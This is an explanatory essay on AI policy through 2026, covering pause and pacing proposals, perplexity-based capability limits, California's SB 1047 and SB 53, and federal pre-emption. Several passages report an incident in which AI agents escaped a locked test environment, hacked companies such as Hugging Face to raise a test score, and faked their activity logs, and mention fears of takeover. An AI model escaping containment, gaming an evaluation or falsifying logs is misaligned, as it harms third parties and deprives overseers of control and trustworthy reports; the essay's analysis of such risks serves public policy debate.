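In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, neither of whom had signed the pause letter, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Some critics repeated the distraction argument. Others pointed out that the statement required no action from anyone, so the head of a laboratory could sign it and keep training models as before.

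The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Hinton; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

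Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. The text did not specify who would decide that scientists agree, and it is hard to see how they could agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. Supporters can answer that drug makers also have to prove safety before they sell. But drug makers can start with a small trial, and the two sides disagree partly over whether there is an equivalent for superintelligence.

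### Laboratory employees ask for a brake

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation faster. There were 1,134 of them on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can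 slow automated model development*, 2026), and later 1,386. They wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The employees said they turned to the government because of competition. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example below, the numbers show how good each outcome is for one of two equally strong companies.

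| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. A promise to slow down doesn't change these numbers, but a fine of 2 points for racing does. Racing is then worth 2 if the rival slows down and 0 if it races, so slowing down is better in either case. This works without anyone changing their mind about AI, but someone has to be able to detect racing, and the fine has to apply to every serious competitor, including those in China.

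### The September calls and Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI development to slow down immediately. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build it, and that the July incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, laboratories in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

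Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Parekh adds that the US and Chinese governments did not take up the call. This mattered because, as Amodei admitted, some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

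On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

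Some of the sharpest critics thought this was far too little. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano had called for a pause earlier that month and thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard the alignment problem is.

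### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the same plan from the other side. He called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026.

Sceptics had already suspected that Anthropic's warnings were business strategy. When the company warned in the summer that AI might soon improve itself, it had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out. The plan could also favour Anthropic because complying would take a larger share of smaller rivals' revenue. If a law required a safety team costing $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the team, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Anthropic already has outside evaluators, so a duty to admit them would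 cost it less than it would cost a rival without any. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so its investors did not seem to expect the plan to do it serious harm.

But parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he insists that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both positions and agrees with them. A company seeking protection from its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also apply to models that advance the frontier, which Anthropic builds and small start-ups don't.

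If Altman and Musk, who run rival laboratories, support the rules, the rules probably don't favour Anthropic alone, but they might favour all the big companies over newcomers. The charge against Anthropic is about motive, and a rule that suits the company could still be a good one. The best protection is to set thresholds that exempt small developers and to let somebody other than the laboratories choose the evaluators.

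### Measuring progress by perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal for limits in two parts. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a common measure and recommended perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only once they can show adequate safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

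A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. To test it, researchers show it a text it has never seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose that for four tokens these were 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is the average of their negative natural logarithms:

(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 4 = 1.04

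Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main loss figures. The other two columns can be calculated from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

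| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Models went from chatting to solving open problems in mathematics as the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would set limits on this scale and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

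Loss has advantages as a measure. Models eventually get nearly every question right on most tests, whereas loss can keep falling. Loss also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who made this point.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it captures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not capture the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o,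 o1 and o3 alike, although they differ on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The later o3 has roughly the same loss and scores 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

A limit on pretraining could even do harm. A laboratory barred from improving its pretraining has a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score by any available means, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score in July. Laboratories could also develop better training methods while they wait, then jump ahead once the limit rises.

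Kaplan adds that the numbers are not comparable, since each laboratory tests on its own code. The numbers also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100, its average loss per token is 1.00 when it splits the passage into 100 tokens and 0.80 when it uses 125. Longer tokens raise the average, so a company could use them to stay away from a limit. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, and a shared test set held by an outside body might solve the problem of private test texts.

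OpenAI's history is perhaps the best argument against relying on loss alone. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in that period. He still wants every laboratory to publish its figures, which seems right, because a measure can be a useful warning sign even if it would make a poor legal limit. Choosing the limit would be difficult even with a perfect measure because, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

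### Who decides, by what measure and with what exceptions

In 2023 the debate was mainly about whether to slow AI development at all. By the end of 2026, several of the people who would have to slow it said they should, and the debate had shifted to the terms of a slowdown.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What it would restrict | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | Training anything stronger than GPT-4 | AI development below that level |
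| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Not specified | Developing superintelligence | All weaker AI |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government, with evaluators inside companies | Early use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Other uses of the model |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Laboratories, by agreement | Passing a common limit on capability | Everything below the limit |

The largest practical difference between the last two is outside verification. Amodei's evaluators could check a laboratory's results. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer. Without one, a laboratory would report its own score on its own secret test, and its competitors would have to trust it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this is equivalent to a promise with no fine for breaking it.

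Exceptions are just as contentious. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI, which requires a definition of that work that companies cannot evade by renaming projects. They reject the simplest definition, everything an AI company does, because companies should be free to use the rest of their computing power for safety research and because outside access to models spreads knowledge of what the models can do. Some work is hard to classify. Teaching a model to find security flaws, for example, helps defenders but also makes the model a better hacker. In doubtful cases, they would count the work as restricted.

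### The case for speed

Accelerationists think that AI should advance as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives". Amodei accepts that needless delay would cost lives if AI can cure diseases, and he expects it to cure most major ones within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

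The stronger part of the accelerationist case is that a delay may not make AI safer. People learned to make aircraft and medicines safer mainly by using them and correcting mistakes, and most of what researchers know about misaligned AI comes from models that a longer pause would have prevented. A slowdown also restrains only the developers who comply, so the most careful ones may fall behind careless or hostile ones. A government that can stop a training run has a power over information and science that it may never give up. Accelerationists can also point out that the 2023 signatories wrongly thought GPT-4 was close enough to danger to justify an emergency stop.

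About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in twenty, delaying it by a year would mean roughly 3 million more deaths, or 0.04% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.7 points. Anyone who thinks that extinction is a serious possibility and that an extra year would help will therefore favor the delay. To argue against it, accelerationists have to show that the risk is negligible or that a delay would not reduce it.

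The July incident makes the first argument harder to defend. The second is unresolved and depends on how people use the time gained by slowing down. Amodei thinks that current models, unlike those of 2023, are a "gold mine" for research on what goes wrong. On that view, the argument about learning from experience now favours slowing down. The objection about who would comply is harder to answer, because one company slowing down alone may well achieve nothing, and getting every company to slow down requires the kind of government power that accelerationists fear.

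Some opponents of restrictions have narrower objections. In another open letter in July 2026, technologists defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign, and replied that it had never advocated banning such models (Willison, 2026). Someone who values open models can favour slowing development of the most advanced systems and still worry that the rules for those systems will eventually apply to all developers.

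### What actually slowed down

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluating its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller-scale research. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period might get longer.

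A six-week delay matters to a company in a race, but the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run is on hold, and other companies don't pause their work.

A waiting period for every new AI model has a larger effect than a single wait because the waits accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the same group's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait postponed it by 37. These delays are still modest because researchers continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. To get the extra year or two that Amodei hopes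 for, companies would have to wait much longer or do less research while they wait. The exact numbers deserve little trust because they come from one model of a process nobody has seen before, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing down to 50 km/h, but corrected this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants the race to stop.

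### Divided researchers or absent governments

The split between ethics and safety researchers is a poor explanation for the failure of the pause letter. The laboratories could have paused despite the letter's critics, but most of their leaders had not signed it. A united appeal might have put more pressure on governments, but there is no sign that the disagreement stopped any government from imposing a moratorium.

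In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slowing down, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had already asked for the tools to do so if necessary. Yet companies took only a few voluntary steps and signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month. This suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of someone with the authority to make every company slow down at once, rather than disagreement among experts. In the United States, only the government has that authority.

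Disagreement among the experts may still have made inaction easier. They agreed on the word "pacing" but used it to mean anything from a 14-day wait to a full stop, and a government asking them for a single measure would have received at least four. Yet governments often have to choose between competing proposals. Sacks objected to the plan itself, not to the experts' disagreement over perplexity, which points to a political divide over regulation inside the government.

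Forecasters at the Swift Centre estimate a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts, according to Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Adding their forecasts to the AI Futures Project's timeline moves its median date back by seven to nine months. The steps taken so far could not achieve nearly that much delay, so the forecasters presumably expect further measures.

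## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the law that followed

American states can regulate AI companies too, and California is home to more of the leading ones than any other state. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have been the country's first AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener, and in November 2026 he asked for several of the powers he had vetoed. The dispute was not mainly between parties, since Newsom, Wiener and SB 1047's best-known opponents in Congress were all Democrats.

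### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, would have had the same duties as its developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting another company's model would have had none of these duties.

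The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Discrimination by a hiring program would not have counted, even if it affected a million women.

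A developer's main duties were:

- **Before training:** protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that explains how to test for critical harms. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it with trade secrets removed.
- **Before release, or before using the model for real work inside the company:** test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use it.
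- **Every year from 2026:** hire an independent auditor.
- **After a safety incident:** tell the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

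### Supporters and opponents

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the wiki entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 members of the Assembly and 27 of the Senate. The Assembly vote was six short, and no California legislature has overridden a governor in more than forty years, so Newsom could stop the bill alone.

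Leading AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on image recognition, also opposed it. None of these opponents came from the AI ethics community, so this split was different from the one between ethics and safety researchers.

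Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic supported it only after Wiener amended it in August. He dropped a planned regulatory division and the criminal penalties for false statements, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

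Eight California Democrats in Congress also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, an unusual step for a state measure. They called the risks "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### The objections and the amended text

Under the amended bill, the attorney general would have had to show that a developer had committed a violation, such as failing to take reasonable care, and not only that its model had done harm. A court would have compared the developer's safety plan with those of its competitors. Some press reports gave the impression that a company would have to pay whenever its model did harm. Michigan Public (2024), for instance, reported that the bill would make companies "legally liable for harms caused by AI models". Companies could fairly complain about the timing, since fines could have begun in January 2026, while the state had until January 2027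 to publish its first guidance on what the duties meant in practice.

Critics also feared that the bill would end open-weight models. Li argued that university researchers depend on such models and would lose access to them. One version of this objection was that no developer can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The bill didn't require this, because its shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controls. (It did require operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who use enough computing power to train a covered model.)

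The ban on releasing dangerous models was a bigger problem for open developers. They had to consider what people might do to a model after its release, and it is fairly easy to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, a company might still have been able to offer it through a website with filters, but probably not to publish it. The bill was therefore harder on open models, as the critics said. Nobody can recall a published model, which is a reason for stricter treatment, but legislators who wanted both safety and open models had to choose. The bill was also carelessly drafted. Read literally, it made the original developer responsible for a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This seems to leave out the cheap removal of safeguards, which the two sides were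 arguing about.

Ng's main objection was that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. This approach makes sense for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on how an employer or a bank uses the program. It works less well for weapons, because someone planning a biological attack will ignore rules about use, so the developer may be the only one the law can influence in time.

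Finally, the members of Congress and LeCun doubted that the catastrophes in the bill were realistic. If they were right, the bill would have imposed tests, paperwork and audits on companies spending over $100 million on a model, but it would have stopped no releases. Those precautions might have prevented a disaster if the critics were wrong. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with a claim about cost, for example that uncertainty would drive companies out of California. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked other companies, which was one of the risks that critics had dismissed as science fiction, though the incident fell far short of mass casualties.

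### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He did not mention liability or open-weight models, but he objected to regulating models by size. A law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

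Someone who wants to regulate AI by use can consistently complain both that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much. Under that approach, a small model that designs viruses would face strict rules, while a large one that drafts emails would not. However, the large model that drafts emails may also be able to design viruses, and the bill's tests concerned only a model's most dangerous abilities.

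Newsom had a point about small models. From 2027 the state could have changed the number of calculations that brought a model under the law, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation, while computing tends to get cheaper. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 calculations would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, although it would be no safer than the same model trained at the old price.

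It is hard to believe that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he found it too narrow. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no minimum training cost, but it uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and applies most of its duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves small developers even further outside its scope. Mowshowitz wrote after the veto that he did "not buy for a second" that Newsom found SB 1047 too narrow. Earlier in the month of the veto, Newsom had given a different reason, telling a technology conference that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", as TheWrap reported. In his veto message, he also noted that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

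Commercial interest therefore explains the veto better than an ideological divide does, though both contributed. Newsom would have looked bad siding with Google and Meta against a united scientific community, but Li, Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill, so he could present the veto as a choice between experts. On the day of the veto, he announced that he was working with Li on a replacement.

### From the working group to SB 53

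Li led the new working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check those disclosures. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer, as a warning. It also recommended incident reports, independent evaluations and wider protection for whistleblowers. It advised against using general measures of company size to decide which companies the rules cover, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

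Wiener expanded SB 53 the following month to put the recommendations into law, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By early September he had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He removed independent audits, which would have started only in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to report some kinds of incident unless somebody was harmed. The final text therefore did not follow the experts' advice on audits or company size.

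| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Those whose model took over 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes, and it had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, but the company decides what it promises |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped |
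| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Incidents to report | Those that raise the risk of a critical harm | Mostly those that cause death, injury or a catastrophe |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risks |
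| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Kept |

SB 53 also added a requirement that companies send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

The weaker bill was no more popular with legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. But Wiener's concessions won the governor's signature and may have softened some companies' opposition. Anthropic moved from cautious support for the first bill to full endorsement of the second, which it preferred for relying on disclosure rather than technical mandates. OpenAI opposed both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still wanted changes and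 complained, as they had in 2024, that the bill regulated large developers instead of risky models.

New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law too. All three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

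### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its first serious test was the OpenAI incident, in which about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At a hearing in August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was not catastrophic.

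That reading is open to question. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test about hacking. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether the law required a report.

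SB 1047 would probably have covered the hack, as Wiener believes. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. The bill would also have given an auditor the right to see the company's unredacted records. In 2026 OpenAI chose which outside investigators to admit, gave them 18 days, and had them agree not to examine how well it had responded to the hack.

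Enforcement is uncertain even where the law clearly applies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI said in its published plan that it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but the Midas Project found no such tiers for the models released since May. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It did assess the models under a separate internal framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. If the accusation is correct, SB 53 is better suited to this case than SB 1047, whose percentage fines required harm or an imminent threat. But a $1 million fine is very small for a company of OpenAI's size, and punishing companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise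 less.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the hack, and the politics have changed quickly. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training and to incidents in which a model could break into another company's confidential data (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency power for the state to shut down dangerous models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

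On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to a single death or serious injury. It would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency and require companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face hack. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) lists it among 21 AI bills introduced that day. Legislators also want to place independent auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The most restrictive proposals include a moratorium and a bill to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which Mowshowitz endorses in *RTFB* (2026), though he would not have done so a year earlier.

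### What the veto cost

California began requiring published safety plans and incident reports about a year later than it would have under SB 1047. The delay for audits is longer, because SB 1047 would have required them from 2026 and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. This fits a former OpenAI employee's estimate, given to Mission Local, that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years".

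Defenders of the veto can argue that the delay produced a law that other states were willing to copy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might turn out badly. A harsher law might also have been challenged in court, or given Congress a stronger motive to override state laws. And SB 53 contains nothing that could stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model.

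But SB 1047 contained most of what the other states copied, including published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom could have signed it and asked the legislature to correct its thresholds in 2025, before the fines and audits began. He still calls the veto "the right decision at the time", and the evidence of danger was thinner in 2024, but the bill gave companies more than a year to prepare for audits, and by the summer of 2026 there was plenty for auditors to examine. On balance, the veto gave California a weaker law a year later. Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack is much less certain, since an annual audit can easily miss what a group of agents does in a few weeks.

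In Tsebelis's model, a modest law can prevent a stricter one unless the veto players change their minds. The hack seems to have changed several of their minds, including Newsom's. He leaves office in January, so if AB 1 passes, Becerra will decide whether to sign it.

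## The attempt to pass a federal AI law in the US Congress

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state AI laws, including California's, and can bar states from regulating a subject at all. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* gives the example of trucking, for which Congress set uniform rules in 1994. Since 2025, Republican leaders have wanted pre-emption in nearly every plan for a federal AI law they have supported. By early December 2026, none had become law.

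### What pre-emption would change

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their own laws but doesn't replace them with federal rules. In this invented example, one state has AI rules with a strictness of 6 out of 10 and another has none.

| Federal law | Rules in the strict state | Rules in the other state | What a national developer has to meet |
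|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor at 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Federal rules at 4, also a ceiling | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column assumes that a developer trains one model for the whole country and so has to follow the strictest rule anywhere. Under that assumption, a federal floor doesn't reduce what the developer has to do, which is why companies that accept federal rules usually want them to replace the state ones. People in the state without a law gain from either kind of federal rule, while people in the strict state lose protection under a ceiling.

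Companies also complain about a "patchwork" of state laws that differ in detail. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours. A company that spends billions on computing can cope with two deadlines, but it would be burdensome if all fifty states defined an incident differently.

Pre-emption of state laws became a condition of passing a federal law because neither party could pass one alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, and Republicans hold 53 seats. A Republican who wants to override state laws therefore needs at least seven Democrats, and a Democrat who wants safety rules needs at least 13 Republicans. Each party can offer votes for the other's goal in exchange for votes for its own.

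### The 99 to 1 vote

Republicans first tried to get pre-emption without offering anything in return. In the spring of 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill, which could pass the Senate by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule restricts reconciliation to provisions that mainly concern the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Inside Privacy explains. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said this put $42 billion at stake.

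Opposition to the AI moratorium was unusually broad. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republican senators among the most ardent opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson.

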